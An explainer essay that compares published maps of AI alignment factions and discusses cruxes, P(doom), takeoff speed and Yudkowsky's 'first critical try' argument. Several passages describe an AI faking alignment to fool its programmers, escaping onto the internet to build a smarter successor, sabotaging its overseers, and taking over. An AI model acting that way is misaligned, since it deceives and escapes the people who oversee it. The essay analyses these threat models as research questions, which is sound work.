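# Maps of AI alignment factions by beliefs about difficulty, takeoff and threats

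## What it means to group alignment researchers by belief

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers expect companies to achieve this as a normal part of building products, while others expect companies to fail and humanity to die out as a result. Several researchers have tried to map these disagreements by sorting their colleagues into camps by what they believe about the danger, regardless of what they work on. A camp, or faction, is a group whose members share several key beliefs and are recognised as a side, by themselves or by others.

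Do such maps yield about three to six coherent factions? The sociologist Randall Collins claims that intellectual fields in general sustain three to six schools, but is there any other reason to expect that number here?

### Five terms

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. Suppose someone wants governments to halt the training of larger models, and she doubts that today's safety training will keep working as models get smarter. Her doubt is a crux if she would drop the demand once she learned that the training keeps working. It isn't a crux if she would still want the halt because she also fears what a government could do with perfectly obedient machines, even if she mentions the doubt often. Cruxes come in degrees, since a change of mind can move a conclusion a little or a lot. A crux-based map groups researchers by the beliefs that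 divide them.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Sean Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate* (May 2026), puts the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy above 99.99%. But people attach their figures to different events, and the figures are nearly useless for comparing two people unless we know which event each has in mind. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an explainer from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, uses the term for the probability of an AI takeover. Other writers mean only extinction, or only catastrophes that follow from a technical failure of alignment, which excludes any harm people deliberately cause with an AI that obeys them.

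Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern when human-level AI arrives. Someone can expect human-level AI next year followed by a slow takeoff, or human-level AI in 2060 followed by a fast one. Speed matters to alignment because a slow takeoff leaves time to see a method fail and fix it.

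A threat model is a specific account of how AI would lead to catastrophe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with researchers from 2023 and early 2024, found that the most common account was a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals. Some interviewees rejected the assumptions behind that account, and some worried more about structural dangers such as instability and extreme inequality. Two researchers can therefore both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% while fearing different things.

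### Seventy agendas or five camps

Surveys of a field more often group people by what they work on than by what they believe. For alignment, the broadest recent attempt is a yearly index that began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which complained that the field had no common knowledge of who was doing what, or of which ideas had been abandoned and which only renamed. The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to the end of November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 research agendas. It gathers roughly 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The review attributes the increase partly to growth in the field, and the accompanying *Methodology* attributes it partly to a more thorough search.

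An agenda is a loosely defined unit. Papers belong to the same agenda because they have similar methods or aims, or because the same people keep working together. "Iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimising its output, has more than 500 full-time staff by the compilers' estimate and no leader, while another agenda consists of about 15 people at a single company. The top-level division was between controlling models and understanding them in 2024. In 2025 it was between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box work, which looks at its internals. The compilers also tried using software to cluster the papers automatically, but were not impressed by the results. Other editors might easily have counted 40 or 100 agendas instead of 70, but they would be unlikely to count as few as five.

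The review leaves out policy, misuse and most work on restraining AI capabilities. This matters a great deal to anyone looking for factions, because a researcher whose central belief is that governments must step in, and who acts on it, will barely appear in the review.

Maps by belief have far fewer groups. *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, by the researcher Richard Ngo, has five, a division he calls "very lossy". *A simple alignment typology* also has five, running from sceptics, who expect no human-level AI in any relevant time frame, to fatalists. The two sets differ, since Ngo has no group of sceptics. Each map is one insider's sketch, not based on a count of researchers, and a person working from memory was unlikely to list 70 groups.

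*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* falls between the two kinds of map when its website sorts the same agendas again, this time by the problem each would help with if it succeeded. The 13 problems on its list belong to one fairly pessimistic view of the field. Twenty-nine agendas address the danger that a model's goals carry over wrongly to new situations, 26 the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 24 the difficulty of specifying human values. None addresses the worry that any plan good enough to rescue the situation might be too complex for humans to check.

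These 13 headings don't work as a map of beliefs. Their counts add up to 128, so the average agenda sits under nearly two headings, and groups that overlap so heavily are not opposing factions. The labels also record the compilers' best guess about what a line of work might achieve, rather than what researchers say they believe. The same caution applies to the review's account of iterative alignment, which lists what would have to be true for the approach to suffice, including that language models scale up to human-level AI, that progress is generally smooth, and that a model would find it hard to deceive its trainers without practice. These are good cruxes, but a person can do the work without believing them, for example because a company pays them to make its chatbot behave well.

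### Same method, different beliefs, and the reverse

Nora Belrose and David Krueger both have papers under the 2025 review's heading "reverse engineering", which means taking a trained network apart to find out what its components compute. Belrose and Alice Rigg rewrite one standard kind of network component as polynomials. Krueger, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Richard Turner find that a language model's internal activations reflect how recently the model was trained on a piece of information. A list organized by method groups Belrose and Krueger together, which accurately describes their papers.

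Belrose and Krueger disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and where it would come from. In the discussion under her *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose put the existential risk from technical alignment failure at 1–2%. She opposed a pause in AI development even if the whole world could agree to one, because she saw a 30–40% chance of tyranny if the effort to enforce it worked. Ngo places Krueger among the researchers who think doom is more likely than not and expect it to come from systemic pressures and the interaction of many AI systems. This account of Krueger's view is second-hand, and Belrose's risk estimate is three years old, but one or both would have to change their minds a great deal to close the gap.

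Companies can do the same kind of alignment work even when their leaders disagree about the risk. Most large AI companies have teams doing iterative alignment, but their leaders' stated P(doom) ranges from about 0% to 25% in Arb Research's table.

Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are the reverse case. Ngo puts both in one cluster, which is more optimistic than Krueger's and more concerned with AI systems that seek power, but the 2025 review lists their work under separate agendas. Christiano's is "extracting latent knowledge", the attempt to read off what a model internally treats as true even when its output is false. Shlegeris's is "control", where researchers assume that the model is already trying to sabotage them and design procedures that still get useful work out of it, without needing to know what it treats as true.

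### Testing whether a belief is a crux

Suppose two people disagree about the total risk and also about some particular belief. We can test whether the belief is a crux between them by replacing one person's value for it with the other's, changing nothing else, and seeing how much the first person's estimate of the total risk changes.

The difficulty is that hardly anyone computes their conclusion from their beliefs, so there is nothing to put the new value into. Herrington's map supplies the missing calculation. He built it with a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that runs research projects, and it takes the form of a tree on a public website. The user first picks an event and a period, say an existential catastrophe within 30 years. The tree then divides possible worlds:

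- Worlds in which AI makes the event more likely, and worlds in which it doesn't.
- Among the AI-driven worlds, those where most of the danger comes from a single AI and those where it comes from several.
- Among the single-AI worlds, those where the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing and those where it has none. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation would have none.
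- Where the AI does have such a model, worlds in which it expects the catastrophe and worlds in which it brings one about by mistake.

That makes five kinds of world at the ends of the branches. The user gives each a weight *w*, the probability of being in that kind of world, and a risk *r*, the probability of the catastrophe there. The weights add up to 1, and the total is

total risk = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + *w*₄*r*₄ + *w*₅*r*₅

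The first branch includes worlds where AI makes nothing worse, so this total also counts catastrophes in which AI plays no part and differs slightly from P(doom).

Herrington gives an example with two people, A and B. A puts the risk in worlds with many dangerous AIs at 10%, and B puts it at 15%. If B persuades A on this point alone, A's total risk estimate rises by 2.2 percentage points. Since the risk in these worlds rose by 5 points, A must give them a probability of 2.2 / 5 = 0.44. (A might think it 80% likely that AI makes things worse, and 55% likely in that case that the danger comes from several systems.) If A persuades B instead, B's total falls by 2.4 points, which implies a probability of 0.48. These probabilities are close, so A and B's disagreement about these worlds is mainly over how dangerous they are.

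In general, replacing one person's value for a risk with the other's changes the total by the risk's weight multiplied by the difference between their values. Even a heavily weighted belief is therefore not a crux between two people who already share it. How much a change of 2.2 points matters depends on how far apart their totals were. If A's total was 12% and B's was 17%, the swap closes nearly half the gap. If B's was 60%, it closes less than a twentieth, so they should focus on their other disagreements.

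Resolving one disagreement can also widen the gap between two people's overall risk estimates. Considering only worlds where AI makes something worse, A and B might both think one dangerous AI and many are equally likely. A puts the risk at 80% with one and 10% with many, for a total of 45%. B puts it at 10% and 15%, for a total of 12.5%. If A now accepts B's figure for many AIs, A's total rises to 47.5%. The gap widens from 32.5 points to 35 because their disagreement about many AIs had partly offset their larger disagreement about one.

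Whether a belief is a crux also depends on the conclusion in question. Suppose A thinks the danger will almost certainly come from one system and B thinks it will almost certainly come from many, but both put the risk at 30% in either case. Swapping their views on one versus many would not change either person's P(doom), but it could change which research each thinks is worth doing.

Swapping one belief at a time works badly when more than one belief supports a conclusion. Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, grants them an easy technical solution for the sake of argument and still thinks a catastrophic takeover likely. He argues that people might not use the solution, and that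 somebody will build an AI that badly wants some outcome, because that looks like the best way to get the outcome, because they think a wholly subservient mind is unethical, or just to see what happens. Swapping only his belief about technical difficulty would therefore not turn him from a pessimist into an optimist. He also expects the most powerful systems to learn differently from today's language models. If they turned out to resemble language models, he says, many of the optimists' points would seem plausible to him.

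Belrose's case against a pause has the same structure. She calls it "disjunctive" because she thinks a global pause is very unlikely to happen and would be dangerous if it did. If she changed her mind on one point, the other would still give her a reason to oppose a pause. You would have to change several beliefs together to change the positions of people like these, which is a fair reason to describe the field in camps rather than one belief at a time.

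Loud disagreements can fail the test too. Pope and Belrose insist that AI systems are "white boxes", and critics call them black boxes. Byrnes hopes everyone can agree that engineers can inspect and adjust every number in a language model, and that they might still need decades to give a satisfying account of why it produced one word and not another. He thinks neither fact alone is enough to make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

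Herrington's tree does not yet show what real researchers believe. Its preset worldviews for prominent figures are AI-generated estimates based on their public statements, and the figures have not endorsed them. The tree also leaves out the beliefs that most maps of the field rely on. One commenter noted that it doesn't ask about the speed of takeoff, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, or whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another said that their own estimate was most closely tied to their beliefs about a strong treaty and the difficulty of alignment, and that the last two branchings seemed irrelevant to it. These beliefs are missing because Herrington wanted a structure that people of every persuasion could accept, so he limited it to bare statements of probability. A belief like "takeoff will be sudden" has no single place in such a tree, because it would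 change both the probability that a single AI dominates and the risk if one does. To test its effect, someone would have to ask a researcher for two overall estimates, one assuming a sudden takeoff and the other a gradual one, and compare them.

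## The published maps and the camps they name

### Orthodox and Reform

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, took up the complaint that AI alignment is a religion. If so, he wrote, it has grown big enough to have a Reform branch next to the Orthodox one. Aaronson had come from quantum computing and was nearly halfway through a year at OpenAI. The Orthodox branch, as he describes it, centres on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on making AI safe since about 2001, and on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The branches disagree on eight points:

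1. The Orthodox expect a few elite engineers to save or doom humanity within a decade or two, and think other events matter only through their effect on those engineers. Reform people see AI as one of several dangers that affect each other. A war over Taiwan, for example, could change which country gets the best chips.
2. The Orthodox see little value in public outreach, because most people can't understand the problem. Reform people think that winning broad public support is close to a moral duty.
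3. The Orthodox fear an AI that pursues some strange goal of its own and deceives people until it can destroy them. Reform people fear bad humans armed with powerful AI at least as much, and expect that danger much sooner.
4. The Orthodox have little interest in safety research on existing models, whose dangers look trivial to them. Reform people think it is one of the few ways to find out which safety ideas work.
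5. The Orthodox worry that an AI could go from apparently harmless to plotting everyone's death in hours or days. Reform people worry about a disaster that experts see coming for decades and still can't get everyone to prevent.
6. The Orthodox talk about a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone from ever building a misaligned AI, such as using an aligned AI to keep the whole world under surveillance. Reform people fear that the step itself would cause the catastrophe.
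7. The Orthodox reject the norms of mainstream science as too slow. Reform people want mainstream scientists to join in.
8. The Orthodox think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, could get whatever it needs by cleverness alone, perhaps by tricking a laboratory into making nanobots for it. Reform people think it would need a stable power supply, good ways to act on the physical world, and probably human allies.

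Aaronson calls the list incomplete. He counts himself as Reform, along with what looked to him like a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies, and he places Paul Christiano somewhere between the branches on the seventh point. Reform people can still worry about extinction. When a reader asked for a number, Aaronson put the chance of human extinction within a century, from any cause, at one in six or higher, and thought that AI would probably play some part if it happened. The label was the first topic when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast the following April.

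Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replied for the Orthodox side. He accepted the first four descriptions as lopsided but basically right, and called the last four mischaracterisations. He wrote that the Orthodox would love to have mainstream science on board and only doubt that it can change quickly enough. They also worry that a pivotal act could backfire, but expect that if nobody attempts one, someone will build a misaligned AI. On these points, the disagreement between the two sides is narrower than the list suggests.

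On the third point, Kokotajlo guessed that AI capable of destroying the world with human help would arrive about a year before AI capable of doing it alone, and saw roughly a 5% chance that people would use it to destroy the world in the meantime. Aaronson guessed that the gap would be decades. This disagreement looks much more like a crux than most of the list does, because misuse adds little to the risk from misaligned AI if the gap is one year, but if it is several decades, we have to survive misuse first.

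Two volunteers' answers are far too few to show whether people fall into the Orthodox and Reform camps. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with six statements on one side and two on the other. A reader of Aaronson's blog agreed with five Reform statements and two Orthodox ones, and with neither side on the remaining point. If the eight beliefs were unrelated and each came down to a coin flip, 22% of people would split six to two in one direction or the other, and fewer than 1% would agree with one side throughout. If there were two tight camps, most people would agree with seven or eight statements on one side. A six-to-two split is therefore unremarkable if the beliefs are unrelated and only mildly surprising if the camps exist.

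The reader with the six-to-two split came to think that two broad clusters probably exist, since some of the beliefs naturally go together. For instance, someone who expects human-level AI to come from scaling up current models has more reason to experiment on them. But the reader worried that Aaronson had described two points rather than two clusters, and that people would drift towards the nearer point simply because it came to mind more easily.

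Several commenters in *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, a LessWrong forum discussion, disliked the map for other reasons. One accused Aaronson of inventing two tribes, choosing a name that made one sound old and conformist, and immediately joining the other. Another thought the only real division in the list was the older one between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and proposed calling its sides "prosaic" and "sharp-left-turn" safety. Prosaic researchers expect to align systems much like today's. A sharp left turn is a sudden jump in which an AI's capabilities carry over to new domains but its alignment does not. This proposal would keep something like Aaronson's fourth and fifth points and drop much of the rest. The same commenter thought that everyone in the field would like scientists to take the risk seriously, and that most people in the field, Reform or not, were wary of campaigning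 among the general public.

### Finer divisions inside the field

*A simple alignment typology* grew out of an attempt to review the alignment plan OpenAI published in August 2022. Its five camps, from most to least optimistic, are sceptics, humanists, empiricists, rationalists and fatalists.

The camps differ mainly in their views on two thresholds. The first, *n*, is the point on the way to human-level AI that researchers must reach before they can solve alignment. The second, *d*, is the point at which the danger becomes unacceptable. If *n* comes before *d*, researchers can solve the problem between the two points at tolerable risk. If *d* comes first, they must either work at unacceptable risk or find a way to solve alignment without advanced systems to study. Empiricists expect *n* to come late because they think researchers learn by building systems and fixing what goes wrong. They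 accept some risk from advancing capabilities as a result. Rationalists worry more about *d* and want to work out as much theory as possible before anyone advances capabilities. Humanists expect people to manage fairly easily, either by coordinating or by solving the problem.

The typology also sorts views by whether they hold that alignment is necessary or possible, which distinguishes the camps at the two ends of the list. Sceptics see no need for it yet, and fatalists think trying is hopeless.

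One commenter objected to the description of empiricists. People can run safety experiments without making models much more capable, for example by looking for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave or training models to report only what they internally treat as true. The typology merges two separate beliefs, that we must experiment and that we must advance capabilities, perhaps because it started from the plan of a company that was doing both. Its author calls it a simplified first pass, says some people mix the empiricist and rationalist views, and worries that it could feed stereotypes. The typology names no members of any camp, so readers can't check whether a given researcher fits.

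Richard Ngo's *Five clusters of alignment researchers* does name members. It puts Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the centre of the MIRI cluster, whose members think doom is very likely. Their reasons include instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain power, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue something else later. Krueger, Dan Hendrycks and Andrew Critch are central to the structural risk cluster, whose members also think doom is likely but expect it to come from many interacting systems. Christiano, Shlegeris and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky belong to the Constellation cluster, which Ngo named after a shared office. Its members are more optimistic and worry mostly about AI that seeks power.

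The other two clusters are closer to ordinary machine learning. Ngo's prosaic cluster includes Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who trust experiments over conceptual arguments, take seriously the idea that models keep improving as they get bigger, and generally expect human-level AI soon. The mainstream cluster includes Aaronson and David Bau. Its members usually worry more about misuse than about misaligned AI, and prefer research that would be useful in many scenarios to research designed to prevent a particular one.

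Ngo presents these as clusters in how people think about risk, but he also sorts people by how they work. Nearly every entry describes how far a cluster's research is from mainstream machine learning, while only three of the five include a view on P(doom). Sorting by P(doom) alone might merge the MIRI and structural risk clusters, and sorting by whether people fear misaligned AI or misuse might merge the MIRI and Constellation clusters. Ngo treats all five as roughly equal in size, but he calls this a gut feeling and says the sizes depend on who counts as an alignment researcher.

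Ngo's list can't predate 2022, when Aaronson took up AI safety, and parts of it may be out of date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He could still be more optimistic than Yudkowsky, because a risk can be meaningful at well below even odds. But anyone using Ngo's list today should check whether each person's views have changed.

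Ngo gave another list in 2026, in a comment on a survey taken before the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who work on existential risk. The organisers had described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Another commenter complained that most of them came from a single circle, "EA/Constellation/Trajan House", meaning effective altruism (a movement that uses reason and evidence to try to do the most good) and two of its shared offices. The commenter estimated that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject. Ngo replied with five clusters outside it: MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a multi-agent or sociopolitical cluster, which he put himself in.

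These groups are of very different kinds. Pause AI is a campaign, so its members share a demand. The Anthropic cluster is more favourable to racing than the Constellation circle, but Ngo says he isn't claiming that it has a coherent worldview, so by his own account it may be just a group of colleagues. He says his own cluster is not very well defined. This is partly because he wanted to know who was missing from the Summit's guest list. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each cluster's biggest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky for MIRI or Hendrycks (whom his older list had under structural risk) for academic machine learning. He guessed that the Summit would get a medium score, though he didn't know exactly who had been invited.

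The LessWrong user aog instead sorts people by "intellectual scene", meaning a few key thinkers, a set of mutually supporting ideas, and usually some shared places to meet. In aog's account, two scenes are the most influential. Members of the one around MIRI, Conjecture, ControlAI and Pause AI have a high P(doom) and want to pause or stop AI development. Members of the one around Constellation, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic work on practical safety techniques and cooperate with AI companies. aog adds a third scene around the forecasting group Epoch, whose members have long timelines, expect a slow takeoff, are optimistic about alignment and fear overregulation. aog also suspects that views on human-level AI go together because people pick them up from friends and popular writing rather than working them out independently, in which case maps of camps partly reflect social ties.

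In the replies, people counted the camps differently. One person said that Google DeepMind's safety staff resemble the Constellation scene at least as much as Anthropic's do, and that Anthropic as a whole has very different beliefs. Another commenter agreed and would split Google DeepMind, Constellation and Anthropic into three clusters. Someone else would keep DeepMind's safety staff and Constellation together, betting that beliefs vary more within each group than between the groups. aog accepted that other divisions would also be reasonable, since one can draw such clusters at many levels of detail.

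### Maps that take in more of the public debate

All of these lists except the typology cover only people who worry about AI, or at least work on making it safe. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, which began as a Facebook post and cites work from 2023, also covers experts who see no reason to worry about existential risk. Its camps are doomers, worriers and dismissers.

Doomers think AI will almost certainly destroy us, and often put P(doom) above 95% or even 99%. According to the post, this is usually because they believe in a "secret sauce" of intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. They expect alignment methods that work on today's models to fail on the first AI that has it, so they think the only safe course is to stop advanced research until someone has completely solved alignment. The post gives Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, as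 examples. A commenter pointed out that Leahy worries for the opposite reason, because he thinks there is no secret sauce left to find. The author conceded that people usually become doomers because they believe either in the secret sauce or in very short timelines. Someone who believes in the secret sauce might be reassured to learn that it doesn't exist, while Leahy would be more reassured to learn that it does and that nobody is close to finding it.

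The worriers are even more mixed. Their estimates of P(doom) run from under 0.1% to over 90%, and the author guesses that they include most people working on AI safety or policy. Some want to push ahead because they think researchers need advanced systems to develop alignment tools, and others call that reckless. Dismissers agree that existential risk should play no part in policy, but for at least five different reasons. They may think that dangerous AI is very far off, that it will arrive gradually enough for society to adjust, that alignment will be easy (the post puts LeCun here), that the remedies would do more harm than the risk itself, or that it wouldn't be so bad for AI to replace us. The last two reasons are compatible with a high P(doom). The title calls the scheme "very oversimplified", and the middle camp in particular is mostly a catch-all for everyone who isn't at either end.

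*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough attempt, with more than 160 footnotes. It identifies three doctrines in public statements by experts and company leaders, and two questions separate them. The first is whether superintelligence will arrive soon and overturn the existing order. People who say no hold the replacement doctrine, and expect AI to take over many human jobs within an economy that we would still recognise. Those who say yes are divided by the second question, whether its builders will be able to control it. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think they will, and that the first country or company to build superintelligence can easily neutralise its rivals' defences and stay on top for good. Supporters of the extinction doctrine think they won't, and that humanity will die out or permanently lose power.

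The argument for dominance begins with AI systems taking over AI research, so that progress no longer depends on how fast human experts can work. Even a small lead then grows by itself, because the leader has the best AI systems doing its research. The leader turns its advantage into new weapons and defences, perhaps including ones that make an enemy's nuclear deterrent useless. Most believers in the extinction doctrine accept the first step and many accept the rest, but they disagree with believers in dominance about whether anyone will solve alignment in time.

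Amadori and colleagues name three people who each fit one doctrine fairly well: Leopold Aschenbrenner for dominance, Yudkowsky for extinction and LeCun for replacement. But they then explain that many believers in dominance also see a serious chance of catastrophe, and they quote both Aschenbrenner and Amodei as examples. Amodei said the chance of something going catastrophically wrong might be 10–25%. They also quote him in support of the dominance doctrine, and in the section on replacement for his view that human labour will eventually lose its economic value. These quotations show that people have argued for each doctrine, but not how many people hold it, since nobody sampled experts or counted their views.

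The four authors work at Conjecture and at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. aog places both organisations in the scene that wants to pause or stop development, and the paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination. These views may have affected how the authors divided the doctrines, but they are no reason to distrust the quotations, which anyone can look up. The replacement doctrine covers everyone from the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to create new jobs and industries, to people who fear that mass unemployment will destroy democracy. The authors admit that it is the most varied of the three doctrines. Grouping these people together makes sense mainly to someone who expects superintelligence and is classifying everyone who doesn't. The three doctrines also leave out anyone who expects several countries to get controllable superintelligence at about the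 same time, without any of them becoming dominant.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026 to announce STABL, a non-profit research organisation. Their map has two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the pace at which organisations change. On this map, people who believe in the power and ignore the bottlenecks are technological determinists. People who see only the bottlenecks treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put themselves in the quadrant that takes both seriously, which they consider short of ideas though not empty. They don't discuss the quadrant that takes neither seriously.

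Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone who sees only bottlenecks replies that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but also ask whether people could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

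Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in the determinist quadrant, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Both groups believe that capability decides nearly everything. They disagree fiercely about whether to build advanced AI, but neither axis covers that question. It would be the main dividing line on a map that sorted people by what they want done, as the physicist Max Tegmark's two camps do.

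Some maps of the wider debate have little room for disagreements about alignment at all. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* suggests listening to people's vocabulary, since one faction talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, requires more than shared beliefs. Members of a tribe must also feel some camaraderie and share events, funders or online forums. On that basis Justen finds five tribes in American politics and technology:

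- AI safety.
- A camp concerned with ethics and bias in present-day systems.
- Effective accelerationism, which wanted AI development to go faster and has mostly merged into the next tribe.
- The Tech Right around the investor David Sacks.
- The populist base of Donald Trump's movement.

This map puts Yudkowsky and his funder-backed rivals in effective altruism in a single tribe, though some other maps place them in opposite corners. The tribe's two wings disagree about whether Anthropic is hypocritical or the most careful company in the race. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder on the effective altruist side.

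Justen's requirement of a community also excludes groups that have only a worldview. Justen doesn't count Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier idea that AI is a "normal technology", because nobody was holding conferences, lobbying or spending millions on it. With STABL, the two have begun to build an organisation of their own. Justen also leaves out academic AI researchers because they lack a shared ideology about AI's future, although Ngo gives them a cluster.

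### The same people on different maps

Amodei and Yudkowsky are in separate clusters on Ngo's map, which contains only alignment researchers. They also fall mostly into separate doctrines in Amadori and colleagues' classification. Kapoor and colleagues link to an essay by Amodei as an example of determinism, and their description of the industry's critics fits Yudkowsky well, so the two are probably close together on their map, even if neither has changed his views.

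A belief can only divide people who disagree about it. Nearly everyone on Ngo's list thinks AI could become extremely powerful, so the camps form around other questions, such as how AI would go wrong and what sort of research helps. On a map that also includes LeCun and Andreessen, the largest disagreement is about how powerful AI will be. The differences among alignment researchers look small by comparison, and whole clusters merge. Amadori and colleagues' extinction doctrine, for example, includes both a sudden takeover by a single system and a slow handover to many systems, and that distinction is much of what separates Ngo's MIRI cluster from his structural risk cluster.

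Aaronson changed his own map in a similar way. On his blog, he had described Reform as a branch of alignment opposed to MIRI. His slides for a May 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), presented it as a separate camp alongside AI ethics, where the worry is dystopia, and AI alignment, where the worry is a superintelligence that destroys everyone in pursuit of a pointless goal. Reform was now for people with either worry who wanted to start wherever they could make progress.

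The number of camps hardly changes with the population mapped. Maps of a few hundred specialists show between two and six, and so do maps of a national debate. The wider maps merge the old camps to make room for new ones, but if factions existed independently of the mapmaker, a wider map should keep all the old camps and add to them. This suggests that the number of camps depends on how many groups a reader can comfortably keep in mind as well as on how people's beliefs cluster.

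In the table, "from 2022" means no earlier than 2022.

| Map | Date | Population | What sorts people | Camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, Orthodox and Reform | November 2022 | People worried about AI risk | Eight pairs of opposed beliefs | 2 |
| *A simple alignment typology* | From 2022 | People with a view on alignment, including sceptics | How close to human-level AI one must get to solve alignment, and how close is too dangerous | 5 |
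| *Five clusters of alignment researchers* | From 2022 | Alignment researchers | P(doom), threat model and distance from mainstream machine learning | 5 |
| *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* | From 2023 | Experts with a view on existential risk from AI | How certain doom is, and whether the risk should affect policy | 3 |
| aog, intellectual scenes | From 2025 | People who think about AI risk | Shared ideas, thinkers and meeting places | 3 named, more implied |
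| Ngo, comment on the Summit survey | 2026 | Groups that say they care about existential risk | Outlook, employer or campaign | 6, including the Summit's own circle |
| Amadori and colleagues | July 2026 (preprint September 2025) | Experts and company leaders on AI's future | Whether superintelligence is near, and whether its builders can control it | 3 |
| Justen | From 2025 | American politics and technology | Shared beliefs plus a community | 5 |
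| Kapoor and colleagues | November 2026 | Responses to AI across society | AI's power to transform society, and the bottlenecks that slow it | 4 quadrants, 3 described |

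## How hard alignment is: pessimists and empiricists

Most of these maps separate factions by how hard they think alignment is. This belief distinguishes Amadori and colleagues' dominance doctrine from their extinction doctrine and explains much of the difference between MIRI and the prosaic cluster on Ngo's list. Hard-alignment pessimists think developers will probably fail to align AI with the methods and time they have. Prosaic empiricists expect to align systems like today's by experimenting on them and improving the methods step by step.

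Pessimists argue that alignment is hard mainly because we don't get many attempts at it, and less because the solution is complicated.

### One attempt that has to succeed

The usual source for this argument is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI keeps on its website with a newer introduction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

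Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work. Machine learning has had such ideas before. For decades most neural networks used a function called a sigmoid, which passes training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers then switched to max(*x*, 0), which is simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky expects AI to become dangerous while developers are still using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, before they have found the simple ideas that work.

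His argument for expecting failure goes roughly like this:

1. At some level of capability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. It might be clever enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked.
2. Below that level, developers can make a mistake, see what went wrong and try again. Above it, a bad enough mistake leaves nobody to try again. Yudkowsky calls the first use of a system above the level the "first critical try".
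3. Developers can't train an AI on the fatal cases directly, because they would have to let it kill people and then correct it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its alignment carrying over to dangerous ones.
4. The two conditions differ a great deal. A more intelligent system has more options in the world and more ways of thinking about them, so some problems will first appear there, and others may return after a patch seemed to cure them.
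5. Developers can't escape by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that one attempt matters more than all the others. Surgeons and bridge builders also often get one attempt, and they usually succeed because they have practised on something similar. The pessimism comes from steps 3 and 4, which are about how poor the practice for alignment will be.

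Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is in order to fool its programmers. If we know nothing about the order in which the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear, and guess that this one falls in the middle, then about half the problems would appear only after AI systems had started to deceive us. Researchers could provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems. Some may be very hard to reproduce. For example, giving an AI a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers would be dangerous, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might not believe in a fake one.

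The chance of overall success depends heavily on the number of late problems. If ten problems appear only above the dangerous level, and developers have an independent 90% chance of having solved each one in advance, they solve all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With three late problems the figure is 73%. Real chances wouldn't be independent, since a team that has solved nine problems is probably good enough to solve the tenth, so the figure for ten problems would be higher than 35%. But nobody knows how many late problems there are, so people with the same opinion of the researchers can reach very different estimates of overall success.

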